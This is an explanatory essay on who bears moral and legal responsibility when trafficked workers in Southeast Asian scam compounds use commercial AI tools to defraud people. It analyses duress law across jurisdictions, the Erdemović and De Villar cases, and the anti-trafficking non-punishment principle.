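# Who is responsible when coerced people use AI to deceive others

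## How an AI-assisted scam passes through many hands

Scam compounds are guarded sites where criminal syndicates run online fraud with a large resident workforce. About three quarters of them are in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia. The workers write to strangers in other countries, win their trust over days or weeks, and persuade them to send money, often for a fake cryptocurrency investment. Traffickers recruit many of these workers with false job offers, and the syndicates then hold them with threats, debt and violence. Such a worker is called a victim-perpetrator, because they suffer a serious wrong and, as part of it, commit another against someone else. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, commercial AI models have also become part of the work, so the long-running debate over who is responsible for the fraud now includes the companies that make and resell these models.

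Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from Kerala in southern India, is one of these workers. Traffickers took him to Tai Chang, a compound in Myanmar, where he was ordered to pose online as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and make each person he wrote to fall in love within four days. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a typical shift in which he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, among them a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. That is over 1,600 people a day, so he can hardly have got past an opening message with most of them. He used software built on American AI models. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue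 of harms linked to AI, identifies it in *Incident 1588* (2026) as KT, which reportedly supported his conversations and tracked his performance. Koorimannil said his captors beat him for poor results, and that he paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) to get out.

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, used ChatGPT directly, without special software. A recruitment agency had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. By his account, kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him over the border to KK Park, another compound in Myanmar, where he worked for four months in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers. He told Reuters that many of them used the free version of ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'*, 2025). He wrote to American estate agents, posing as Texas cattle ranchers and Alabama soybean growers who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. When an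 agent asked about the housing market in a US town, he pasted the question into the chatbot and used its answer. The bosses supplied a script for each day of the week and wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money. Workers who fell short were beaten and given electric shocks. Reuters could not verify every detail of his story, but it broadly matched what about a dozen other forced labourers had told the agency. An anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue also confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from the compounds.

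Koorimannil's story is part of a wider investigation by the Associated Press and *FRONTLINE*, the documentary series of the US broadcaster PBS. The reporters had tens of thousands of leaked files from scam centres and interviewed 58 defrauded people and three dozen current and former scammers, according to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. These sources show how the work is done, but they are a poor guide to how common any one practice is.

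Nobody has a firm count of the workers in scam centres. In July, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the current UN figure of up to 300,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. In February, *A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), had given a figure of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. Both figures include workers who were not trafficked. OHCHR holds that most of the workforce was deceived about the job or the conditions, and it regards people deceived into this work as trafficked, which would put the number trafficked well above 150,000. Yet the UN's migration agency, the IOM, spoke of tens of thousands, as the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026) reported. These estimates are unlikely to converge soon because governments do not reliably screen the people who come out of the centres. Some workers are there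 voluntarily, and how freely the rest act is a separate question.

### One message, step by step

The best description of the software is Michael Di Girolamo's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), written for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that worked with the Associated Press. *Deceptive by Design* examines KT and a second set of tools, the 007TG suite, which scammers in the Philippines had used. Di Girolamo drew on interviews with scammers, company websites and the programs' code. Some of that code was encrypted, and the 007TG companies shut down in December 2025, near the end of his work, so he inferred parts of the description and marks them as inference.

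In this invented exchange, the pastry chef in Turkey writes to Ella that business has been slow. KT's features would allow an answer to pass through the following steps.

The wording comes from a general AI model. A model provider, here OpenAI or Google, trains the model and sells access to it through an API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The provider normally earns a small fee per request, but nothing from workers like Okindo, who use the free version. It can see the text that arrives and the account that sent it, but not the room, the batons or the money, and a request to put a friendly remark about slow business into Turkish looks like ordinary translation. The provider can learn more from patterns across many requests. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that the company banned for translating and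 generating short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp alerted the company to another Cambodian operation. When requests come through somebody else's product, the provider may see only one account for all of that product's users.

The next party is the tool vendor, the company that builds the model into a product. KT Smart Translation brings a user's social media accounts on 14 platforms into one program and translates the conversations, in over 100 languages, using Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or the South Korean service Papago. It also contains a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The user gives the chatbot information about a trade or profession, which it retains and uses to suggest replies that fit the role. A worker with little schooling can pass for an engineer or a fund manager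 this way. The program also has a web-search chatbot that runs on GPT-4 and another chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini, both for factual questions, so a worker can do with a click in the same window what Okindo did by copying and pasting.

SCRM Champion, from the 007TG suite, goes further by generating automatic replies across 15 platforms. It also files targets the way a sales department files customers, so one worker can hand a half-persuaded target to another. These functions have lawful uses, and the vendors presented their products as aids for Chinese firms selling abroad. Customers could pay KT in cryptocurrency. KT records the chats, but it is unknown whether its staff can read them. A 2024 job advertisement for building SCRM Champion asked for a function that would let users send texts to "customer service" for a translation check before they went to the target. Di Girolamo could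 not tell who ran that desk, but if the vendor staffed it, its employees would have been reading the scams as they happened.

The syndicate's managers buy the tool and decide how to use it, which makes them the deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority. They also set the quotas and scripts and take the proceeds. Customers of these two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to a blockchain analysis that the Associated Press commissioned. The managers also see more than anyone else in the chain. KT can translate the recorded chats into Chinese at any time, so a Chinese-speaking overseer can follow an Indian worker's conversation with a Turkish baker. CloudSeven, another 007TG product, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops, logs their hours and gives managers AI-generated reports on their behaviour. Its code can call more than 20 models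 from American, French and Chinese developers, although Di Girolamo could not establish which of them, if any, does the monitoring. SCRM Champion tracks shifts of emotion in the targets' replies. Di Girolamo thinks managers probably use this to judge whether a worker is on course for his quota, in which case the same kind of model that helps deceive the target also helps decide which workers are beaten.

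Armed groups back the managers. The Tai Chang compound is in territory controlled by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a militia. People rescued from the compound said the militia's soldiers tortured and beat workers there.

The operator, the person at the keyboard, reads the baker's message in translation, picks or edits a reply, and sends it. He knows that Ella does not exist and that the friendship is meant to end in a theft. Other workers may take over the conversation later, so he may never learn what the baker loses or where the money goes. The main benefit to an operator coerced by threats, confinement or debt is avoiding punishment.

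The reply then travels over a messaging platform. The company behind it wants many active users and earns money from advertising or business fees, so a single scam message is worth almost nothing to it. On a service with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the company cannot read the message in transit, but it can see that an account is new, writes to a great many strangers, and is reported by users. Several tools in the 007TG suite are meant to undermine those signals. Promo Picasso gives each account its own internet address to lower the risk of a ban, and iMX System carries over a banned account's data, so the user loses little when an account is banned.

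Carriers move the platform's data. The Associated Press found in *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* that one in five signals from devices at four Myanmar compounds went through a company registered in the US, though the sample covers only devices that reported their location. The carriers say they cannot see what their networks carry, and that they answer valid abuse reports and cooperate with the police. They earn ordinary connection and hosting fees.

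The baker, the target at the far end of the chain, sees a photograph, a name and fluent Turkish, and is the only person involved who doesn't know the chain exists. If he pays, the money typically passes through bank accounts in other people's names, into cryptocurrency wallets and back into the banking system through brokers.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" has at least four senses, and people who seem to disagree about who is responsible for the baker's loss are often using different ones.

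In the causal sense, people are responsible for whatever their conduct helped to bring about. This includes nearly everyone, even those who supplied the electricity. Okindo got out after Thailand cut the power to KK Park and other compounds, which forced his captors to release some of the workers. Until then, Thai electricity had been one of the causes of the fraud. Someone who is a cause in this sense may be entirely innocent, so identifying the causes is not enough to decide whom to punish.

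Someone deserves blame when resentment, reproach or punishment would be a fitting response to what they did. Most accounts require that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had enough control to do otherwise. The coerced operator has the knowledge but little of the control, while a model provider can close an account at any time but may not know that it should. Only the syndicate's managers plainly meet both conditions.

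Legal liability means that a court can make someone pay or punish them. It only loosely matches blame. In many legal systems, the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it took all reasonable care, and plenty of blameworthy conduct breaks no law. The Associated Press found no evidence that the American technology companies in its investigation had done anything illegal, but it questioned how vigorously they enforce their own terms of service, which forbid illegal activity.

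Finally, a person can be responsible in the sense of having a duty to prevent or repair a harm. Blame and liability mostly concern what someone has already done, while this duty concerns what someone should do next. It can fall on a party simply because that party is well placed to act, as a passer-by with a rope has a duty to help a drowning stranger he did not push. Sascha Meinrath, who teaches telecommunications at Penn State University, complained to the Associated Press that facilitating scams currently costs companies in the US nothing. His complaint is about liability and prevention, so it would hold even if nobody at those companies deserved blame, and a carrier does not answer it by saying that it did nothing wrong.

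### Justification and excuse

Someone who causes harm can avoid blame by having a justification or an excuse. An act is justified if it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard does nothing wrong by breaking into an empty cabin to stay alive, even though she damages someone else's property. A person has an excuse if the act was wrong but they are not to blame for it, as when someone does serious damage while sleepwalking. On the usual view, someone who gives in to a threat that few people could withstand also has an excuse. Criminal law calls this plea duress.

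A coerced operator might plead justification or excuse. A justification usually requires that the act prevent something worse than it causes. One lie told to escape a severe beating might meet that test. Thousands of attempts to take strangers' savings are much harder to justify, since each new target adds to the harm while the threat to the operator stays about the same. An excuse depends less on that comparison and more on what anyone could fairly expect of a person in the operator's place. It can also be partial, reducing the blame without removing it.

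Whether the operator's act is justified or only excused also matters to other people. If it is justified, then on a common view the target has no complaint against him, and a third party may help him do it. If it is only excused, the target has been wronged, may resist, and can seek someone else to hold responsible. An excuse covers only the person who has it, so the operator's fear does not excuse the manager who caused it or the vendor who sold the manager his software. They need excuses of their own. Suppliers usually plead ignorance, which excuses them only if they had no good reason to know about the scam.

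### A simplified case

The real cases have gaps and disputed details, so a simpler composite case is useful for comparing different arguments about the same facts.

A man accepts what he believes is an office job abroad and is instead held in a compound. The syndicate sets him a daily quota, and its managers beat him when he misses it. He works with a translation and reply program from a vendor that advertises on Telegram and takes payment in cryptocurrency. The program uses the vendor's account with a general AI model to generate its text. The model's provider forbids fraud in its terms and has never dealt with the syndicate. The man sends the messages over a platform that cannot read them but can see how many strangers each account writes to. One of those strangers replies, and after three weeks of daily conversation she sends $40,000 to what she believes is a trading account. The syndicate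 keeps the money.

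## The view that coerced operators are guilty unless the duress defence applies

On the most traditional view, the man in the simplified case is guilty like any other fraudster unless his situation meets the legal conditions of duress. He knew the messages were lies, he sent them, and a woman lost $40,000. The fact that traffickers deceived and confined him is evidence of the threat, but not a separate defence.

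This view gives weight to the target's interests. Her loss is the same whether the person typing was a free man working on commission or a prisoner, and she did nothing to put him in the compound. The duress defence is consistent with this because, as Yeo (2004) explains in *Considerations of Time and Space in Duress*, it is an excuse, so the act is still wrong even if the operator is excused. A court therefore has to examine what the particular operator faced before it excuses him.

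Respect for adults as agents also supports this view. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued in *Persons and Punishment* (1968) that wrongdoers have a right to punishment, since the alternative is to manage them like patients whose conduct is only a symptom. Operators in a compound still make choices, such as how hard to press a hesitant target. Fitzgerald (2024) reports in *Protecting Forced Offenders* that some can get out by finding replacements, which may make them traffickers too. A rule that attributes everything operators do to the syndicate treats someone who deliberately lets a target go the same as someone who takes a target's last savings to earn a bonus.

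Judges have given most weight to the argument that a generous duress defence would help gangs. In 1975 Lord Simon of Glaisdale, a British law lord, warned that such a defence could become "a charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". The Court of Appeal for England and Wales repeated the warning in *Dao & Ors v R* (2012), an appeal by Vietnamese workers whom police had found in a cannabis factory in London. The workers said a gang had hired them as cleaners, threatened them and padlocked the door.

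The warning is more convincing for some scam-compound workers than for others. A syndicate that has locked a man in loses nothing if a foreign court convicts him two years later, so his conviction hardly deters it. But an easy excuse would help willing recruits, who could join for the money and claim coercion when the police arrive. Recruiters could also use it as a selling point. The judges base the warning on common sense, not on evidence about how recruiters behave.

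### The tests side by side

The modern English test for duress comes from *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Hasan, a former driver for a woman who ran an escort agency, forced his way into a house with a knife and tried to steal a safe. He said the woman's violent boyfriend had ambushed him that day, threatened his family, and sent a man with a gun to make sure he did it. The jury convicted him, and the Lords upheld the verdict. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion on duress, wanted to tighten the defence wherever judges had a choice.

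Four other duress tests are useful for comparison. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template, and many US states have drawn on it. *Dixon v. United States* (2006) is the Supreme Court's main decision on duress in federal cases. Keshia Dixon bought guns illegally and said that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. Section 94 of Singapore's Penal Code descends from the Indian Penal Code of 1860. The Rome Statute is the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. It covers only crimes such as genocide and war crimes, so nobody would face trial under it for an ordinary romance scam, but states from many legal traditions agreed on its duress rule.

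| Element | England (*Hasan*) | Model Penal Code, section 2.09 | US federal courts (*Dixon*) | Singapore, section 94 | Rome Statute, article 31(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Death or serious injury to the defendant, close family or someone in their care | Unlawful force against anyone | Death or serious bodily injury | Death of anyone | Death or serious bodily harm to anyone |
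| Immediacy | Harm would follow a refusal at once or almost at once | No fixed rule | Imminent | "Instant" | Imminent, but serious bodily harm may also be "continuing" |
| Chance of escape | No defence if the defendant could have gone to the police or otherwise avoided the crime | No fixed rule | No reasonable legal alternative | Not in the text, but judges consider it | The act must be a necessary and reasonable way to avoid the threat |
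| Proportion | A sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same; no defence to murder | A person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist | No separate rule | No weighing; no defence to murder or to capital offences against the state | The defendant must not intend a greater harm than the one avoided |
| Voluntary exposure | No defence if the defendant should have foreseen that these associates might use compulsion | No defence if the defendant was reckless (for some crimes, negligent) | No defence if the defendant was reckless or negligent | No defence if the defendant entered the situation willingly, or from fear of anything less than instant death | No rule in the text |
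| Burden of proof | Prosecution must disprove duress | Prosecution must disprove duress | Defendant must show it is more likely than not | Defendant must show it is more likely than not | Prosecution |

The burden of proof may decide more compound cases than any other element. An operator's evidence is mostly his own word, perhaps supported by scars and the testimony of former colleagues now living in several countries. In an English trial, once he has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must make the jury sure that he was not under duress, but it would struggle to investigate in militia-held territory in Myanmar. In *Dixon*, by contrast, seven of the nine justices held that the defendant had to prove her own duress. The same evidence could therefore lead to an acquittal in London and a conviction in a US federal court. Lord Bingham thought that because duress is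 so hard to disprove, its other conditions should be strict.

English courts compare a defendant who claims duress with a person of reasonable firmness who shares some of his characteristics. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a jury may take account of age, sex, serious physical disability or a recognised mental illness, but not a timid character or a low IQ. A worker can therefore rely on a psychiatric disorder caused by months of torture, but not on being easily frightened by nature.

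The threat must also have been made to get the defendant to commit the crime charged. In one case cited in the guidance, a man robbed building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him with violence. His defence failed because the lender wanted money and had not told him to rob anyone. A compound worker who owes a debt is usually also ordered to defraud people, so he should meet this condition unless he ran his own scams to pay off the debt.

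### Killing and fraud

International judges divided most sharply over duress in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995 he took part in shooting Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm near the village of Pilica. He said that he refused at first and was told to line up with the prisoners and be shot too. He estimated that he killed about 70 people. He pleaded guilty before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and in 1997 its appeal judges had to decide whether a soldier who had killed innocent people under such a threat could ever be acquitted.

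Three of the five judges held that duress was no defence to killing innocent people. National laws disagreed, with common-law countries generally refusing the defence for murder and many civil-law countries allowing it, so two of the three openly decided on policy grounds. They thought international law should give innocent people absolute protection and that duress could only reduce the sentence. Antonio Cassese and Ninian Stephen dissented. Cassese argued that without a special rule on killing, the general rule on duress applied, including its requirement that the harm done be proportionate to the harm avoided. He thought a defendant would rarely meet that requirement but might if the prisoners would have been killed anyway. Erdemović eventually received five years instead of the ten the trial judges had first imposed.

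Fraud avoids the issue that divided them, because none of the five tests excludes it and the operator is not choosing between his life and someone else's. Most people would rather lose money than be beaten with an electric baton, so it is easier to show that the fraud was proportionate to the threat. Cassese's point about futility applies only in part. A manager can give a hesitant worker's target to a colleague, much as any soldier could do the shooting at Pilica. But a scam depends partly on the writer's skill and persistence, and a target may escape because her new correspondent is clumsy.

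### What a threat does to responsibility

The philosophical background to these rules goes back to book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm and a man whom a tyrant orders to do something shameful while holding his family hostage. Aristotle calls such actions mixed. Nobody would choose them for their own sake, but the person does choose them at that moment, so they are closer to voluntary actions than to being blown off course by the wind, and they can be praised, blamed or pardoned. He thinks people deserve pardon when they give in to pressure that human nature cannot bear, but that some acts, such as killing one's mother, are so terrible that no pressure could force a person to do them. Modern duress law has much the same structure, with a test of ordinary human firmness and, in many countries, a short list of crimes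 that the defence never covers.

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, proposed a stricter test. *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973) argues that a threat coerces someone, and so removes their responsibility, only if their desire to avoid the penalty is so strong that they would comply whether or not they thought it reasonable. A threat that only gives them a good reason to comply does not meet this test. In an earlier paper, he described a man who decides to do something, is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and acts on his original decision. Frankfurt considered him fully responsible even though the threat left him no alternative. The same reasoning applies to a worker in a scam compound who would have run the scams for the commission anyway.

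Most operators probably fall somewhere between panic and free choice. Barclay's (2022) *Necessity and coercion in Scots criminal law* distinguishes a constrained will, where emotion has impaired a person's reasoning, from a constrained choice, where the person tries to do the best thing in bad circumstances. Someone who keeps up a warm conversation for three weeks is planning and remembering, so constrained choice is usually the better description. On Frankfurt's account, that person may remain responsible for what they did, though they may deserve little blame for it. The law is more lenient, since it can acquit someone who weighed their options calmly if a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in.

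Lawyers mostly regard duress as an excuse. Chan (2012), in *Developments in Duress*, quotes an English judge who called it a "merciful concession to human frailty". Peter Westen and James Mangiafico disagree in *The Criminal Defense of Duress: A Justification, Not an Excuse* (2003), and the Model Penal Code accommodates both views by letting a defendant argue separately that he chose the lesser evil. English law treats the defence as personal, which is consistent with its being an excuse. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, a court can convict someone who took part in a crime even if the person who carried it out has a defence of duress.

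### The trial of Rizalyn De Villar

Singapore tried Rizalyn De Villar, a 35-year-old Filipina who had worked in a Cambodian scam compound, on one charge of belonging to an organised criminal group and another of conspiring to cheat people in Singapore. Both sides accepted that a woman had approached her in March 2025 with a job in Cambodia, according to the South China Morning Post's *Suspected Filipino scammer reveals how Cambodian ring conned Singaporeans* (2026). De Villar expected to do office work for an online gambling company for $1,500 a month. CNA's *Filipino woman jailed for being part of Cambodia scam syndicate* (2026) reports her testimony that she discovered only later that the place was a scam compound. She also said that she had wanted to go home.

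Wong (2026), in *Woman who was part of Cambodian scam group targeting S'poreans*, reports that De Villar's trial ended on 24 August. She had been in the compound from 29 March to 24 April 2025, when the syndicate asked her to move to another compound in Laos. Its 78 members posed as bank officers and government officials, using uniforms, staged backdrops and AI-generated imagery, and the police linked it to 528 reported cases and losses of S$52.5 million. The prosecution accepted that De Villar had failed a test set by the syndicate and had not successfully scammed anyone. Her lawyer said that she had essentially done nothing except be there.

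Judge Thian Yee Sze convicted De Villar on both charges. The judge found that nobody had coerced De Villar, who had substantial freedom and her own phone and could have got help or at least tried to leave. The prosecution had asked for at least 27 months and the defence for 18, both after taking off three months for the information De Villar gave the police. The judge sentenced her to 25 months, giving most weight to deterring others.

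That reasoning relies heavily on the phone. In an earlier Singapore case that Chan discusses, *Public Prosecutor v. Ng Pen Tine* (2009), a Malaysian driver carrying drugs over the border had two phones, stopped for petrol, and passed police and customs officers. The judge still acquitted him, partly because he was acting under duress. The driver believed that the gangster who had threatened him was powerful enough to make any call for help dangerous, and the gangster's men were following his car. Whether a phone offers a way out therefore depends on who would answer and what would happen next. De Villar would have been calling for help in Cambodia, where, according to Fitzgerald, a senior anti-trafficking official had said that only 40 or 50 of some 3,000 people investigated were real victims. The judge may still have been right about De Villar, since freedom of movement counts against coercion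 whatever the police are like, but a phone alone would prove much less in a locked compound.

Another member of the same syndicate received a shorter sentence although he had joined knowingly. Tan (2026), in *Jail for man fired from Cambodian scam syndicate that targeted S'poreans*, reports that Yip Chee Ming, a Malaysian, visited the compound in 2024, went home to consider the offer, and returned to work as a caller for $1,800 a month plus commission. He cheated nobody, and the syndicate fired him on his second day of work. He was sentenced to 16 months and two weeks in jail. The sentences are not directly comparable, because Yip pleaded guilty to one charge and stayed for days, while De Villar went to trial on two charges and stayed for nearly four weeks. Still, once the judge had rejected coercion, the false job offer did little to reduce De Villar's sentence.

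### The tests applied to the simplified case

The man in the simplified case has a better claim than De Villar, because the syndicate holds him and its managers beat him. Voluntary exposure is not a problem for him either, because he thought he was taking an office job. Section 94 includes a helpful illustration in which robbers seize a blacksmith and force him to break down a door. The blacksmith keeps the defence if they threatened him with instant death. The man's position would be worse if he had returned after a visit home, or had ignored obvious signs that his employers were criminals. Under the English test, what he should have foreseen counts against him even if he did not foresee it.

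In Singapore, the defence fails unless the operator reasonably feared that the managers would kill him. Elsewhere, a threat of a severe beating is enough. However, many compounds also rely on fines, withheld passports and locked gates. In *Dao*, the Court of Appeal said provisionally that a threat of confinement should not count without a threat of death or serious injury. It accepted that confinement could make a threat of violence more frightening, but had no doubt that the convictions were safe. The police had found a key, a stocked kitchen and working phones in the factory.

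He has a reasonable chance of meeting the proportionality requirement, at least for this one target, because a jury could accept that an ordinary person would send false messages to escape repeated beatings. The Rome Statute's comparison of harms is harder to satisfy if a court adds up the harm to everyone he deceived.

His most serious problem is showing that the threat was immediate. If he refuses to send the message that steers the woman towards the fake trading account, nothing happens to him at that moment. His managers check the quota at the end of the day, and he might still meet it with somebody else, so the beating is hours away and not certain. He faces roughly the same situation every day for three weeks. To English courts, that delay suggests that he had time to avoid the crime. The word "imminent" in the federal American test raises a similar difficulty, and "instant" in section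 94 raises a worse one. The Model Penal Code lets a jury consider the three weeks as a whole, and the Rome Statute's reference to continuing harm fits his situation closely.

The English rule makes sense for most defendants, because delay usually gives them a way out. The Court of Appeal's *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016) concerned Olivia Brandford, an 18-year-old who carried heroin and crack cocaine for her boyfriend after he told her that a gang had threatened him. She had a night to think about it and went out alone to buy latex gloves for packing the drugs. She could have gone to the police instead, so the trial judge was entitled to keep the defence from the jury. But more time does not help a prisoner escape, and Yeo gives the example of a captive whose captors can carry out their threat whenever they choose. For this reason Yeo wants Singapore to drop the requirement of instant harm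 and judge the chance of escape separately.

### Whether courts can read "immediate" flexibly

Supporters of the traditional view can reply that judges already know how to deal with this, so compound workers need no special rule. In the 1990s, in a case about Iraqis who had hijacked a plane to flee, the Court of Appeal held that a threat must be imminent but need not be immediate. If Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, the court said, English law would not have denied her a defence on the ground that she had not waited for the Gestapo to knock. *Brandford* cites that example and establishes that a threat can count even when a messenger passes it on. Courts consider whether the defendant reasonably believed the threat, how soon the harm would follow and whether the defendant could have avoided it.

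Singapore's judges have interpreted the word "instant" with some flexibility. Chan explains that hours may pass between the threat and the crime, as they did on the Malaysian driver's journey, provided that the harm would quickly follow a refusal. The driver met that condition because the people following him could have acted at any point on the road. By the same reasoning, a worker whose supervisor walks past with a baton is under an instant threat all day, if he reasonably fears that the supervisor would kill him. A defence lawyer could make a similar argument about monitoring software that takes screenshots of workers' desktops, because constant observation helped make the driver's fear reasonable.

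This reply excuses some operators, but English judges have become less willing to stretch the test since *Hasan*. In that case, Lord Bingham disapproved of an earlier decision that had excused two young women who lied in court after a gang threatened to cut them up. He objected that nobody could have carried out the threat in the courtroom. Since then the Court of Appeal has repeatedly treated having time to act as having an opportunity to escape the threat, and in *Brandford* it said it would be reluctant to widen the defence. Fitzgerald cites the further objection that tests of compulsion work badly for continuing control when there is no immediate danger. In 2015 Parliament gave trafficked people in England a separate defence, in section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act.

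When the duress defence fails, judges can still pass a lighter sentence. The Court of Appeal cut Brandford's sentence from 28 months to 21, partly because of her boyfriend's pressure and her age, but it left her conviction in place. Under the traditional view, the man in the simplified case could also be convicted and given a lighter sentence, because his managers waited until the evening to beat him.

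## The view that trafficked operators should not be punished

Many anti-trafficking lawyers think nobody should put the man in the simplified case on trial, so he should never have to argue about when the beating would have come. They rely on the non-punishment principle, under which states should not punish trafficked people for unlawful acts that result from their trafficking. Punishment here includes arrest, immigration detention and deportation as well as prosecution. *The Non-Punishment Principle and Restorative Justice* (Wechsler, 2026) adds that a judge who only takes trafficking into account at sentencing does not satisfy the principle. The conviction and lighter sentence that the man would get under the traditional view would therefore still breach it.

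The principle does not protect trafficked people from punishment for everything they do. A worker who robs a roommate for his own reasons can still go to prison.

### Reasons for the principle

Supporters argue first that trafficked people do not deserve blame. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, ASEAN (2025), argues in its *Guideline on the Implementation of the Non-Punishment Principle*, a non-binding document for its member states, that a trafficker's use of force or fraud leaves the victim without criminal intent. That goes too far, because the man in the simplified case knows his messages are false and means the woman to believe them. Fitzgerald makes a better argument, based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that punishment is fair only for someone who could have kept the law. On this view, punishing the man would be unfair if he had no fair chance to refuse, even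 though he intended the fraud.

Fitzgerald also argues that none of the usual purposes of punishment applies. On one theory, retribution takes away an unfair advantage the offender has gained, but here the syndicate keeps the money. The threat of prison cannot deter a worker whose managers will beat him if he obeys the law, and he is unlikely to defraud anyone once he is free. This reasoning fits the simplified case well. It is weaker for workers who earn commission, although Fitzgerald regards the small sums syndicates pay as another means of control.

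Another reason not to punish trafficked operators is that governments that have joined anti-trafficking treaties have a duty to protect trafficked people, which includes identifying them. If police charge a returning worker with fraud without asking how he came to be in the compound, the state fails in that duty and then makes him suffer for its failure. This argument is strongest against a state whose own officials took bribes or ignored complaints. Singapore had no part in recruiting Rizalyn De Villar, so in her case the argument supports only a duty to check whether traffickers had recruited her.

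Punishing the workers can also help the traffickers. Managers tell workers that the police will arrest them if they escape, and each prosecution makes the threat more believable. ASEAN argues that traffickers deliberately shift the legal risk onto their victims so that police spend their time on the workers. A worker who expects to be charged is also unlikely to go to the police or testify, although he may be the best witness against the people who held him.

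Prosecutors can reply that the threat of a charge produces witnesses too. De Villar's information earned her three months off the sentence the prosecution asked for. But Wechsler describes a Texas case in which this kind of bargain failed. A trafficker beat a woman Wechsler calls Yvette, threatened her family, and coerced her into helping to rob a friend. Yvette also booked the motel rooms in which he sold a 16-year-old girl. Prosecutors offered her a much shorter sentence for testifying against him, but she froze when she had to do so in front of him. She is now serving 23 years. ASEAN holds that protection should never depend on whether a victim cooperates. This gives up some of prosecutors' leverage in the hope that more people will come forward. Whether it produces more testimony overall is an empirical question that arguments about incentives cannot settle.

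### From the UN protocol to the ASEAN Guideline

The main treaty on trafficking, the UN protocol of 2000, often called the Palermo Protocol, defines it by three elements. There must be an act, such as recruiting or harbouring someone; a means, such as force, deception or abuse of a vulnerable position; and the purpose of exploitation. If a trafficker used any of those means, the victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant. If the victim is a child, the definition doesn't require any of those means. The simplified case meets all three elements, because the syndicate recruited the man with a false job offer and held him to profit from his forced labour.

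The protocol does not mention punishing victims, although in 1999 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urged its drafters to tell states not to detain or prosecute trafficked people for offences such as illegal entry and prostitution. In 2002 the High Commissioner's office recommended a broader rule covering any unlawful activity that is a direct consequence of trafficking. A working group of the protocol's member states now interprets the protocol's stated aim of protecting victims with respect for their human rights as including the principle of not punishing them.

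Later treaties and EU law address the punishment of victims explicitly, but they leave the decision to the state, and none gives an individual worker a right not to face charges. Article 26 of the Council of Europe's 2005 anti-trafficking convention requires states to provide for the "possibility" of not penalising victims for unlawful activities, to the extent that they were compelled to take part. Article 8 of the EU's 2011 directive requires that authorities be "entitled" not to prosecute or penalise victims for crimes they were compelled to commit as a direct consequence of trafficking, and a 2024 amendment extended this to other unlawful activities. ASEAN's 2015 convention obliges its members to "consider" not holding victims liable for acts directly related to their trafficking, subject to domestic law.

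Much therefore depends on national law. According to ASEAN's survey of its members and Fitzgerald's account of Thailand, most of the region's provisions were written for other offences.

| Country | Link required between offence and trafficking | Offences covered | Covers fraud in a compound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | No provision | None | No |
| Laos | Directly related | Illegal immigration, prostitution | No |
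| Myanmar | Not specified since 2022 | Trafficking, immigration, work and document offences | No, though action against victims needs an official body's permission |
| Thailand | Status as a trafficking victim | Immigration, document, prostitution and work-permit offences, false information | No |
| Malaysia | Directly related | Immigration and document offences | No |
| Singapore | No provision | None | No |
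| Indonesia | Coercion by the trafficker | Any | Yes |
| Philippines | Direct result of trafficking, or obedience to the trafficker's order | Any | Yes |

Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar host most of the Mekong compounds, and none has a non-punishment provision that covers the fraud itself. Malaysian law recognises "any illegal activity" as a form of exploitation, so a court there could find that a syndicate trafficked a man to make him commit fraud. But the provision meant to protect him covers only offences involving his visa and papers. ASEAN recommends that states treat any list of covered offences as non-exhaustive and apply the non-punishment principle to every offence, however serious, that has the required link to trafficking.

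### Compulsion and causation

Lawyers describe that link in two ways. Under the compulsion test, the principle protects people whose traffickers forced them to commit the offence. Under the causation test, it protects people whose offence resulted from their trafficking, even if no one forced them to commit it.

The man in the simplified case passes both tests. The syndicate brought him to the compound to commit fraud, so his messages are a direct result of the trafficking, and its managers beat him when he missed his quota. He could fail the compulsion test only if a court interpreted it like duress and asked what would have happened at the moment he refused to send a message. ASEAN warns against that reading and wants compulsion to cover all the means in the trafficking definition, including deception and the abuse of a vulnerable position.

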